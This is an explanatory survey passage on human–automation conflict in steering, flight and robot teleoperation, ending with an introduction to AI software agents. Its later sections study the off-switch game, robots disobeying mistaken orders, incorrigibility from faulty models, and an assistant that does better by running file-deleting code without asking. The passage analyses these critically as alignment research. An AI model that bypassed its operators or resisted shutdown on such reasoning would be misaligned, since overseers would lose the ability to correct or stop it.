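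How many false alerts are tolerable depends on what the alert does. Highlighting the current mode on a display takes only a glance from the pilot, so a system might do this for every mismatch. Removing a display for four seconds could be dangerous close to the ground. Even if the two signals were independent, a system that removed a display whenever both were present would do so for 200 crews who had no conflict and 86 who did.

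## When operator and automation push on the same control

When a driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel, the conflict between them can be slight or strong, whereas an alert is either on or off. If a lane-keeping system pulls on the wheel as the driver steers round a pothole, the strength of the conflict is the force with which the two oppose each other, and it can change within a fraction of a second. Engineers can measure this force, predict it with a model and design the automation to keep it small.

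### Measuring opposed torque

The force that turns a wheel is torque, measured in newton metres (N m). George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, calculate conflict from the driver's torque $\tau_h$ and the automation's torque $\tau_a$. When the two have opposite signs and both are larger than 0.2 N m, the conflict is

$$c = -\,\tau_h\,\tau_a,$$

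and otherwise it is zero. If the driver turns left with 2 N m and the motor turns right with 1.5 N m, the conflict is 3. It is zero if both turn left, or if the driver's hands only rest on the wheel.

The product of the two torques does not show which is larger. A driver who pushes with 3 N m against the automation's 1 N m has the same conflict score as one who pushes with 1.73 N m against 1.73 N m, although the wheel moves only in the first case. The score also cannot distinguish a driver who wants a different path from one whose tense arms resist every movement of the wheel.

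### What the operator can feel

In haptic shared control, the operator and the automation both apply force to the same wheel or stick, and the sum of the two forces moves it. The operator feels the automation's push and can give way or push harder.

Blending has no such physical contact. Software takes a command from each side and sends the machine a weighted average:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{operator}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{automation}}$$

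With $\alpha = 0$ the operator has full control, and with $\alpha = 1$ the automation does. According to Farhadi and colleagues, the commands can be forces, velocities or positions, and $\alpha$ can stay fixed or change during the task. For example, $\alpha$ may rise with the robot's confidence in the inferred goal or depend on how close an obstacle is.

If the operator steers 10 degrees left, the automation steers 10 degrees right and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the wheels turn 4 degrees left. Nothing resists the operator's hand, so the only sign of a disagreement is that the machine turns less than expected, which could also be due to wind or a delay. In Genua and colleagues' experiment, operators steered the robot arm with an Xbox controller and watched a screen, so they could notice the robot's help only from how the arm moved. A haptic wheel lets the driver feel the direction and strength of the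 disagreement immediately, but not the reason for it, such as whether the camera has detected a cyclist or missed a hole.

The two arrangements also differ in how the operator can prevail. A driver stronger than the motor can overpower it. In blending, a larger command helps only up to the end of the stick's travel, and the operator's share stays at $1-\alpha$ unless the software changes it. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* works out what happens at $\alpha = 1$. The modelled driver's steering no longer affects the car's path but still takes effort, so the best command is zero and the driver relaxes. This assumes the driver knows about the loss of authority. A driver who is unaware of it may keep steering without effect, and even an aware driver may need time to get ready when control returns.

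### A game of two pushes

Game theory offers a way to predict how hard each side will push. In the simplest case, the position $x$ of the control is the sum of the driver's push $u_1$ and the automation's push $u_2$. Each side has a target $r_i$ and tries to minimise its tracking error plus its effort:

$$J_i = (x - r_i)^2 + \rho\,u_i^2, \qquad x = u_1 + u_2$$

The weight $\rho$ sets how much effort counts. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can lower its own cost by changing only its own push. Setting the derivative of each cost to zero gives $u_i = (r_i - x)/\rho$, and adding the two pushes gives

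$$x = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{\rho + 2}.$$

Let $\rho$ be 0.1, and suppose the driver's target is +1 and the automation's is −1. The driver then pushes with +10, the automation pushes with −10, and the control stays at zero. Each side has a cost of 11, although the cost would be only 1 if both stopped pushing. Neither can stop alone, because the other's push would carry the control far to the wrong side of zero.

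If the automation has inferred the right target, the driver and the automation each push with 0.48 and together reach 0.95. A driver with no help would push with 0.91 and reach 0.91, so correct help nearly halves the driver's effort.

The driver and automation can push in opposite directions even when their targets are on the same side. If the driver wants +1 and the automation +0.8, the driver pushes with 1.43 and the automation pushes back with 0.57. In this example, the automation opposes the driver whenever its target is less than 91% of the driver's. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) simulates similar cases for overtaking, one where the driver and automation plan different manoeuvres and another where both want to overtake but along different trajectories. The game suggests why inferring the right manoeuvre may not be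 enough to stop the two from pushing against each other.

A Nash equilibrium is only one assumption about how the two sides respond to each other. *Game-theoretic modeling of the steering interaction* compares it with three others for a driver and a collision-avoidance system. In a decentralised model, each side steers as if it were alone. In a Stackelberg game, as *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020) explains, one side leads and the other follows, whereas in a Nash game they act simultaneously. In a cooperative Pareto solution, neither side can do better without making the other worse off. For targets of +1 and −1, the assumptions lead to very different forces:

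| Assumption | Driver's push | Automation's push | Position | Driver's cost | Automation's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | +0.91 | −0.91 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Nash | +10 | −10 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Stackelberg, automation leads | +2.37 | −1.60 | +0.76 | 0.62 | 3.37 |
| Pareto, lowest total cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As leader, the automation accounts for the driver resisting harder pushes with more force, so it pushes with 1.60 instead of 10. It gives up most of its target, but its cost is still much lower than in the Nash equilibrium. The decentralised model seems almost harmless in this conflict, but it fails when the two sides agree. If both want +1 and each steers as if alone, they overshoot to 1.82.

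### From a single push to continuous steering

A car's response to the wheel takes time, so steering models use a differential game, in which both sides act continuously on a moving system. The state $x$ is now a list of quantities such as the car's distance from the intended path and its heading error. In the version that *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* uses, the system is linear and the costs are quadratic:

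$$\dot x = Ax + B_h u_h + B_a u_a, \qquad J_i = \int \left( x^{T} Q_i\, x + u_i^{T} R_i\, u_i \right) dt$$

The subscript $h$ stands for the human and $a$ for the automation. The matrix $A$ describes how the car moves without steering input, and $B_h$ and $B_a$ describe the effect of each side's steering. Side $i$ weights errors by the matrix $Q_i$ and effort by $R_i$. In equilibrium, each side steers in proportion to the errors, $u_i = -K_i x$. Each side's best gain $K_i$ depends on the other's, so a program has to find both together by solving two coupled Riccati equations.

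In an example with invented figures, a single error changes at a rate equal to the sum of the driver's and the automation's corrections, with a weight of 1 on errors and 0.1 on effort. A driver alone would correct at 3.16 times the error per second. With the automation, each side corrects at 1.83 times the error, for a total of 3.65. The error then halves in 0.19 seconds, compared with 0.22 for the driver alone. But if the automation fails silently and the driver keeps the lighter correction, halving the error takes 0.38 seconds. The model therefore predicts that good automation will leave a driver slower to correct errors than an unaided driver in the first moments after a failure.

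*Limited Information Shared Control* (2022) supports the use of such games with evidence that people who interact by touch converge to a Nash equilibrium. But a motor may not behave like another person, so the model also needs tests with drivers. In *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model* (2022), six people drove in a simulator while an automated controller intervened in the steering. The researchers recorded the drivers' steering and searched for the model parameters that best reproduced it. The fitted weights estimate how much each driver cares about staying on the path and about avoiding effort. The sample is small, and a good fit does not prove that drivers calculate an equilibrium, because another rule might produce the same steering.

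Drivers may also disagree with the automation because they judge a danger differently. *A game-theoretic driver steering model with individual risk perception field generation* gives each driver a map of perceived risk around the car, based on how severe crash injuries could be and how the risk declines with distance. A cautious driver's map would lead to a wider berth around a parked lorry. The model then predicts the path the driver wants and how hard the driver will steer to keep to it. The researchers fitted the model to simulator data from thirty people.

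The largest practical difficulty is that the automation does not have the driver's cost function. *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* points out that an engineer can calculate the equilibrium only when all the cost functions are known, and that the automation's own cost function should depend on the human's. The human may also misjudge the automation. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) therefore has the robot estimate the person's actual behaviour during the task and adapt to it, rather than assume that the person plays the optimal strategy. The method addresses imperfect steering towards a shared goal, so it would not by itself resolve a disagreement about the goal.

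### Torque conflict and the feeling of being understood

George and colleagues tested how measured conflict relates to what drivers experience. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore a virtual-reality headset and drove 1.4 kilometres of rural road, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles approached. Their speed was fixed at 50 km/h, and they controlled only the steering. In every automated trial, the automation followed a recorded path and would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened, as if it had failed to detect the motorcycle.

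Each person drove once by hand, four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control. Under traded control, the automation disengaged when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 N m. It re-engaged gradually once the torque had been below that level for more than a second.

With haptic shared control, drivers reacted to the failure 1.33 standard deviations faster. Their maximum torque was 0.57 standard deviations lower, and their minimum time to collision with the motorcycle was 0.35 standard deviations longer. The difference in reaction time is hard to interpret because the researchers detected the reaction from the onset of torque conflict in one mode and from the change of authority in the other. Average torque conflict did not differ significantly between the modes.

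After each trial, drivers rated statements from 1 to 10. The more torque conflict there was, the less they felt the car understood their intentions (slope −0.34, $p = 0.001$). But the automation never inferred anything about the driver. It followed the same kind of recorded path whatever the person did, so low conflict was enough to make people feel understood. A manufacturer could therefore produce this feeling by tuning the steering forces, without improving how well the car infers intent, and drivers might then trust the car too much.

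Conflict was not significantly related to whether drivers felt they were working with the car or understood it. In an exploratory analysis of haptic shared control, drivers felt more in control when there was more conflict. This was one of many relations tested without correcting for the number of tests, so it may be due to chance. Still, pushing against a motor and winning could plausibly make a driver feel in control. In written comments, participants described subtle forces as a useful sign of what the car intended, and strong forces against their own intention as taking control away from them.

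The averages cover a whole trial of about 103 seconds, while a struggle over the wheel may last one or two seconds. George and colleagues suggest measuring conflict around particular events instead. They treat their results as preliminary because they had few participants, all from one university.

### Adapting the force to the driver

The automation can reduce opposed force by pushing less when the driver clearly wants control. A tighter grip is one sign that the driver does. Sensors on the forearm can estimate how firmly the driver is holding the wheel by measuring the electrical activity of muscles through the skin, a method called surface electromyography.

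*Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) compared guidance of fixed strength with guidance that weakened or strengthened as the driver's grip tightened. Drivers used relatively little torque and wheel movement when a tighter grip weakened the guidance. In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021), 18 people made double lane changes in a simulator, both attentive and distracted. In both states, adaptive guidance led to a lower workload and a lower risk of leaving the lane than manual driving or fixed guidance. Distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the fixed guidance. Following it is sensible when the automation's path is right, but would lead drivers into an obstacle that the automation had missed.

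*Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) applies a similar principle in simulations where the driver and the automation both detect an obstacle and compete for control of the steering wheel. The automation yields when the driver's arms are stiff enough to steer well, and in another mode it takes authority from the driver to avoid the obstacle.

Grip and stiffness are ambiguous evidence of intent. Drivers may grip the wheel tightly because they have chosen a path, or because they are frightened and have no plan. In the second case, automation that yields to a tight grip would withdraw just when the driver needed it.

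### Adapting the path

Weaker guidance reduces the force of a disagreement, but the driver and the automation still aim for different paths. Moving the automation's path towards the driver's removes the disagreement. In the static game, moving the automation's target from 0.8 to 1 turns a push of 0.57 against the driver into one of 0.48 in the driver's favour.

George and colleagues' participants complained about the car's timing, for example when it returned to its lane too early, but the recorded path could not adapt to them. D'Intino, Olivari and colleagues address this problem in *Haptic Assistance for Helicopter Control based on Pilot Intent Estimation*, for a helicopter pilot in free flight, where no designer can know the desired path in advance. They propose estimating what the pilot intends and using that estimate to determine the forces on the controls.

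As with the robot arm, an operator who gives in to a wrong push will seem to confirm the automation's estimate. And automation that followed the driver exactly would never oppose one who was drifting off the road.

### When two safe commands make an unsafe one

Suppose a tree trunk lies across the middle of a wide road, and a car has to move at least 1.5 metres to either side to clear it. The driver steers for a point 2 metres to the left and the automation for a point 2 metres to the right. Both choices are safe. If left is negative, blending sends the car to

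$$-2(1-\alpha) + 2\alpha = 4\alpha - 2 \text{ metres}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the car hits the middle of the trunk. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it is 1.2 metres further left but still hits the tree. Only values below 0.125 or above 0.875 avoid the collision. A system that raises $\alpha$ smoothly as its confidence grows has to pass through the dangerous range.

Averaging is safe when every point between the two commands is also safe. If the driver had aimed for 2 metres to the left and the automation for 3, every weighted average would have cleared the trunk. An obstacle splits the safe commands into two groups, and averaging a command from one group with a command from the other can produce an unsafe one.

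Haptic shared control can fail in the same way, since the wheel stays straight when the driver and the automation apply equal and opposite torques. The driver at least feels the automation pushing back and may give way in time.

One remedy is for the operator and the automation to agree on a side before their commands are combined. *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making* (Rothfuß, 2022) models such agreements in two ways. In a negotiation, each party makes offers and gradually accepts less. In a war of attrition, each party holds out, although delay hurts both, until one concedes. Experiments with a search-and-rescue robot and in a driving simulator applied these ideas. Reaching agreement takes time, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second, so these methods suit decisions that are still some way off.

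Another remedy is a safety filter, which leaves the operator's command alone if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with the nearest safe one:

$$u = \arg\min_{v\ \text{safe}} \lVert v - u_{\text{operator}} \rVert^2$$

A driver who steers for 1 metre to the left of the trunk's centre ends up 1.5 metres to the left, and one who steers for 2 metres notices no change. The filter needs information about the trunk but not about where the driver wants to go. It also needs a rule for a driver who heads straight for the middle, because both sides are then equally near and a small tremor could make the filter switch back and forth between them.

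*Safety with Agency* (2025) developed such a filter for car racing. It improved drivers' sense of agency, comfort and satisfaction compared with conventional safety filters, but did not significantly improve lap times. The study warns that drivers may come to rely on the filter and fail to develop their own skill, and suggests adding cues that prompt them to act before the filter has to.

### Limiting the harm of a wrong estimate

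An automation that infers intent will sometimes be wrong, so a designer also has to decide how much damage a wrong estimate can do. In the static game, the driver wants +1. The table compares two ways of restraining the automation, one that makes its effort count ten times as much and one that limits its push to 2 units:

| Automation | Wrong target (−1): driver's push and position | Right target (+1): driver's push and position |
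|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91, reaches 0.91 | 0.91, reaches 0.91 |
| Unrestrained | 10, stays at 0 | 0.48, reaches 0.95 |
| Effort counts ten times as much | 2.50, reaches 0.75 | 0.83, reaches 0.92 |
| Push limited to 2 units | 2.73, reaches 0.73 | 0.48, reaches 0.95 |

Both restraints let the driver overcome a wrong estimate. Weakening the automation throughout also removes most of its help when it is right. The limit removes none of that help, because correct help never reaches 2 units in this example.

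Uzun, İnanç and Yıldız (2024), in *A robust human-autonomy collaboration framework with experimental validation*, pursued the same aim for flight control at Bilkent University in Turkey. Their design always keeps the pilot in control and adjusts the automation's assistance so that it does not interfere when the estimate of the pilot's intent is wrong. In experiments with people at the controls, performance improved significantly when the estimate was accurate, and pilots kept control of the aircraft when it was faulty. The second result is the important one because many studies of shared control report only how well the assistance works when the inference succeeds. Keeping control is a minimum, however, since a pilot may do so and still fly less accurately, or work harder, than without assistance.

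An earlier paper from Bilkent, *Enhancing human operator performance with long short-term memory networks*, describes a neural network that works alongside the pilot. The researchers developed it using a mathematical model of a pilot who adapts to the aircraft, similar to Tohidi and Yildiz's. A simulated pilot may not react to unwanted help as a real one would, so the later experiments with people are more informative.

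Like hindsight optimisation for the robot arm, the method in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) does not require choosing a single goal. The automation intervenes only when it estimates that its action would be better than the operator's for every possible goal. Eight people used a game controller to land a spacecraft at a target in the video game Lunar Lander. They succeeded in 14.0% of attempts without help, 68.2% with an automated copilot and 91.7% when the copilot intervened only under this rule. These players did very poorly without help, so a skilled operator would probably gain much less.

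Restraints also limit the automation when the operator is wrong. Suppose a driver falls asleep and slumps against the wheel with a push of +3, while the automation correctly aims for −1. Without a limit, the automation would push with −3.64 and bring the control to −0.64. With a limit of 2 units, it can only bring the control to +1, which is on the wrong side of zero.

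## Deciding whether the operator or the machine should prevail

Limiting the automation's force helps a driver who is steering round a pothole but not one who is asleep against the wheel. The designer therefore also needs a rule for whether the driver or the automation prevails. The rule must work even though the automation can only estimate what the driver wants and whether the driver is awake.

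### Four possible rules

The simplest rule is that the operator always prevails, as in the older UN steering regulation. The automation then does not have to assess the driver, but it also cannot stop a driver who deliberately does something dangerous.

Envelope protection lets the operator act freely within set limits, but the machine prevails when the operator tries to exceed them. On an Airbus A320 in normal operation, the flight computers limit the bank angle and the angle of attack however far the pilot moves the sidestick. Automatic emergency braking similarly leaves the driver in control of the speed until the system calculates that a collision is imminent, although many systems let the driver cancel the braking. Such limits depend on sensors, and a single faulty sensor can cause a conflict like those on the 737 MAX.

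Authority can also depend on competence. Software compares how well the task is going with how well it should be going, and transfers control when the gap is too large. Researchers at the University of Birmingham built such a system for remotely operated robots. Finally, the operator and the automation can negotiate, as in Rothfuß's experiments with a search-and-rescue robot.

Envelope protection requires an estimate of the machine's state, which sensors can often measure well. A competence rule also requires judging the operator, which is much harder to do accurately.

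### The off-switch game

A machine that can overrule its operator might also prevent the operator from stopping it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine has a reason to leave its off switch working. In the model, a robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is $U$. It can act at once, bypassing the human, shut itself down for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the human's benefit, but only the human knows $U$.

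Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average, and stopping is worth 0. A human who judges correctly allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, the value falls to

$$6(1-\varepsilon) - 8\varepsilon = 6 - 14\varepsilon.$$

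Deferring is better than stopping when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.43, so the robot can benefit from asking someone who is wrong two times in five.

That tolerance shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is good | Best alternative to deferring | Value of deferring | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Stop, 0 | $6 - 14\varepsilon$ | 43% |
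| 0.80 | Act, 4 | $8 - 12\varepsilon$ | 33% |
| 0.95 | Act, 8.5 | $9.5 - 10.5\varepsilon$ | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | Act, 9.7 | $9.9 - 10.1\varepsilon$ | 2% |
| 1 | Act, 10 | $10 - 10\varepsilon$ | 0% |

The result thus depends on whether the machine is uncertain that its action is good, and whether the human's choice is informative about that. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses by deferring to a fallible one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler has little idea, so it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the child's reach.

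A constant error rate is pessimistic about adults, who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore let the probability that the human allows an action rise with its value $U$, as $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$. A larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human, the reverse of its meaning in the goal-inference formula. With $\beta = 5$, the human wrongly blocks the good action 12% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 2% of the time. Deferring is worth 5.1, compared with 4.9 for a human with the same overall error rate who is equally likely to misjudge either action.

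Designers cannot make a machine safer simply by adding uncertainty. In simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

### When a robot should disobey

An off switch can only veto an action. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a human who orders a particular action at each step and a robot that may do something else. The robot infers the human's preferences from all the orders so far. The researchers define its autonomy advantage as the extra reward it earns compared with following every order:

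$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\right]$$

If the human always gives the best order, the best robot provably always obeys. But if the human sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model can do better than an obedient one.

Suppose a hospital robot can make its nightly delivery through a quiet corridor or a noisy one. A nurse prefers the quiet one but orders the noisy one by mistake 10% of the time. A robot that always obeys takes the preferred corridor 90% of the time, while one that has learned the preference ignores the mistakes and always takes it. If the nurse ordered the quiet corridor only 60% of the time, learning the preference would eventually improve accuracy by 40 percentage points instead of 10, but the robot would need about 40 orders on average, rather than two or three, to become 95% confident of the preference. Milli and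 colleagues find the same pattern in simulations, where robots eventually improve more on obedience when humans are less rational, but take longer to do so.

The calculation assumes that an unusual order is a slip. The nurse may choose the noisy corridor tonight because the quiet one is flooded, and a robot that has no information about the flood would overrule a sensible instruction.

An incomplete model of what the human cares about can reverse the result. Suppose the robot can take a noisy 5-minute route, a quiet 8-minute route or a noisy 12-minute route, but its model includes only time. The 5-minute route is best if the nurse prefers short trips, and the 12-minute route is best if the nurse prefers long ones. The quiet route is never the best choice under this model, so the robot never follows the nurse's order to take it.

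In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than those that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what matters to the operator should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

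How the robot estimates preferences also matters. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the preferences that make the human's orders most probable and ignores any prior. It chooses the same actions even if it misjudges how error-prone the human is, whereas the robot that is optimal with a perfect model may act differently. The maximum-likelihood robot also follows the first order whenever some set of preferences in its model would justify that order.

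Milli and colleagues use this property to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have chosen each ordered action if it had received only that order. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing features, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

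A robot can also object to an order but leave the final decision to the user. One requirement in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) is a chain of command through which the user can override an objection. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a supervisor who orders a robot to carry a crate that exceeds its rated load. The robot can comply, refuse and express concern, or refuse and offer to bring a dolly. Offering the dolly serves the supervisor's purpose without the risk of overloading the robot, if the robot has correctly inferred that the purpose is to move the crate.

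### If the machine's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that both results give the least protection when people most need an off switch. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the game in which only the human knows the goal, and a corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. A robot with a programming error may be confident but wrong, and it will then have no reason to obey.

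In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. One robot in ten has a sign error that turns the −50 into +54, so it chooses the risky action whatever the human orders. The result is −50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5 and makes it negative. A shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot values shutting down at 0 and the risky action at 54.

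If the robot instead has separate code that always carries out the command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. The average value is then $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. But a faulty robot may find a way to avoid the situation in which the command works. Rewarding it for accepting shutdown creates new problems. A large reward makes even a sound robot shut itself down, and a reward that exactly offsets the loss from shutdown fails if avoiding the command brings even a tiny benefit. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

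Carey also finds a gap in the ten-order check. Suppose a robot's software treats two different actions as the same one, and the robot always performs the worse of the two. It will record that it predicted every order correctly, pass the check and then do the wrong thing. If the better action is shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown commands permanently.

Any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others, as a commenter notes on the Alignment Forum page for *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. But an off switch exists to deal with faulty implementations, so it should depend on as little of the rest of the system as possible. The post itself concentrates on three other assumptions: the game is played once, the human is rational and asking has no downside. In the worked example, a robot that is 99% sure gains only 0.2 from consulting a perfect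 human. If the time or attention spent asking outweighs that gain, the robot does better by acting without asking. The post suggests that behaviour close to corrigibility may still prevent the worst outcomes.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, criticise *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) for representing an irrational human as someone who picks the worst option. They instead model a human who confuses options of similar value, and a robot that learns from the human's choices, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter. They again find that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

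### If each side has half the information

The original game assumes that the human has all the relevant information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a software assistant is about to run code that deletes files. The person knows whether the computer has version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

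| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code, the average is $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. The assistant can therefore do better by sometimes bypassing the person, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its interests.

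Telling the person the type of code would solve the problem. The person could then allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. But Garber and colleagues show that partial remedies, such as giving the person more information or allowing limited communication, can make the best assistant defer less often.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference above the task reward instead of relying on uncertainty. In the file example, such an assistant would always ask and accept an average of 1. The paper also proves that deference and benefit are separate properties, so a machine that always obeys can still do harm if the operator's orders are bad.

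### Fighting over a mobile robot

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) tested the Birmingham switcher with real operators and showed what happens when the machine's assessment of competence is wrong. Operators could steer a robot with a joypad or send it to a point on a map. The software compared the robot's motion with what an ideal planner would do to reach the chosen point, and switched between manual and autonomous driving if the robot did much worse. The operator could also switch at any time.

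Sixteen people drove a simulated robot through a maze-like arena. Later, 12 people used a real robot to search part of a university building for hazard signs and for toy meerkats and teddy bears that represented victims.

| Who could switch | Simulation: time | Simulation: switches | Real robot: time | Real robot: switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 418.5 s | 10.4 | 327.9 s | 9.1 |
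| Operator and software | 374.2 s | 13.6, including 1.3 by the software | 349.5 s | 15.1, including 3.4 by the software |

In the simulation, people finished significantly faster and reported less workload when the software could also switch. Practice may account for part of this, because the same people had already used an identical set-up. With the real robot, the difference in time was not statistically significant, but people switched significantly more often when the software could switch too. If operators reversed each of the software's 3.4 switches, that would add 6.8 switches, slightly more than the actual increase of 6.

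Chiou and colleagues attribute the extra switches to a conflict for control. The software was designed on the assumption that the operator was heading for the chosen point, but some operators moved closer to a sign to read it, and others manoeuvred slowly through a narrow gap beside a box. When the software detected poor progress, it took over, and the operators took control back to finish what they were doing. A pause of a few seconds after each switch did not stop the repeated switching. Runs with more switches by the software also took longer, perhaps because the conflict slowed operators down, or because the software took over more often from those who were struggling.

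### Adding intent, attention and negotiation

Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) gave the switcher two more kinds of evidence in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*. A webcam tracked the direction of the operator's head to estimate whether they were attending to the screen. A Bayesian algorithm inferred the operator's intended destination from the robot's heading and its distance to each candidate.

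The rules have an order of priority. If the operator is looking away while the robot is moving under manual control, the software takes over. If the operator is attentive and seems to be exploring a place of interest, the software leaves the operator in control however slow the progress. Only then does it consider how well the robot is doing. Thirteen people used both versions in a simulated disaster area:

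| Average per run | Earlier switcher | With intent and attention |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Switches by the software | 11.62 | 5.54 |
| All switches | 28.15 | 16.38 |
| Time to finish | 283 s | 272 s |

All the differences except the one in time were statistically significant. (The paper prints a $p$-value of 0.23 for collisions, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.023.) Participants attributed most collisions to conflicts, which is plausible because control kept changing while they steered through tight spaces.

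Conflicts still occurred about once a minute with the new switcher. The study also cannot separate the effects of inferring intent and monitoring attention, because the new version added both at once. Since the software used prior knowledge of the area to recognise exploration, it might still interrupt an operator who stopped to inspect something unexpected.

Negotiation can settle a disagreement without first establishing who is right. Panagopoulos and colleagues describe 2022 work by Rothfuß, Chiou and others in which the person and the software negotiate over control and gradually make concessions. Suppose each side starts with points that reflect the strength of its bid for control and loses one point a second. If the operator starts with ten and the software with six, the software gives way after six seconds. An operator with a strong reason to stay in control can hold out, and neither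 side can block a decision forever.

They also describe a 2017 scheme by Owan and colleagues, in which either agent can propose a transfer of control but the other must consent. This prevents the two from repeatedly taking control from each other, but an operator who has fainted cannot consent, so the scheme would need a time limit. Ganeriwala and colleagues' system, for example, switches sensors if the pilot has not answered within five seconds.

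### Conflicts shorter than the operator's reaction

Deferring and negotiating both take time, and operators can be slow to respond, as many pilots were when the autopilot disconnected in Pizziol and colleagues' experiment. An operator who needs seconds to respond cannot settle a conflict that lasts less than a second, even with full formal authority. Until the operator responds, the outcome depends on the machine's default behaviour.

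In the off-switch game, stopping is always available and has a value of zero. This assumption suits a robot that can stand still, but not an aircraft on its final approach or a car about to hit something. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car's sensors indicate a 30% chance of a real obstacle, and that the loss is 1 for braking needlessly and 50 for failing to brake for a real obstacle. Braking has an expected loss of 0.7, while waiting for a driver who answers too late has an expected loss of 15. Even if there were time to ask, asking would be better than braking only if the driver were wrong less than about 4.5% of the time.

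The car should therefore brake first and let the driver cancel. This order works because braking is largely reversible. When the Teslas braked unexpectedly, their drivers could usually press the accelerator and continue. Acting first would be a bad rule for an action that nobody can undo, such as firing a weapon. For such actions, the designer should look for a default that gives the operator time to decide, such as slowing down or holding fire.

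### Accountability when authority moves

If a machine must act before anyone can intervene, the people who set its limits and defaults have already made part of the decision. The UN's 2024 regulation on driver assistance still leaves responsibility with the driver. That is easier to justify when the driver can see what the system is doing and has time to correct it than when harm follows within a second of the system's action.

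Frequent switching makes assigning responsibility even harder. With the earlier switcher in Panagopoulos and colleagues' experiment, control passed between the operator and the software about every ten seconds. If the robot hits a wall one second after the software returns control to the operator, the operator was formally in charge but may have had no chance to prevent the collision. An investigator would need to establish who had control, when it changed, what the operator's display showed and how much time the operator would have needed to avoid the collision.

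A log can supply this only if the machine can detect every change of authority. The software on Onera's helicopter, for example, would have recorded automated flight while the safety pilot was flying by hand. The log should also include orders and refusals. If the supervisor in the crate example overrides the robot's objection and the crate falls, the log should show that the robot gave a warning and that someone with the authority to overrule it did so.

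## Conflicts between users and AI software agents

AI software agents often keep detailed logs of orders, actions and objections. Such an agent consists of a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands or operate a web browser. The model proposes an action, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, 2026). Many of these agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write and maintain software.

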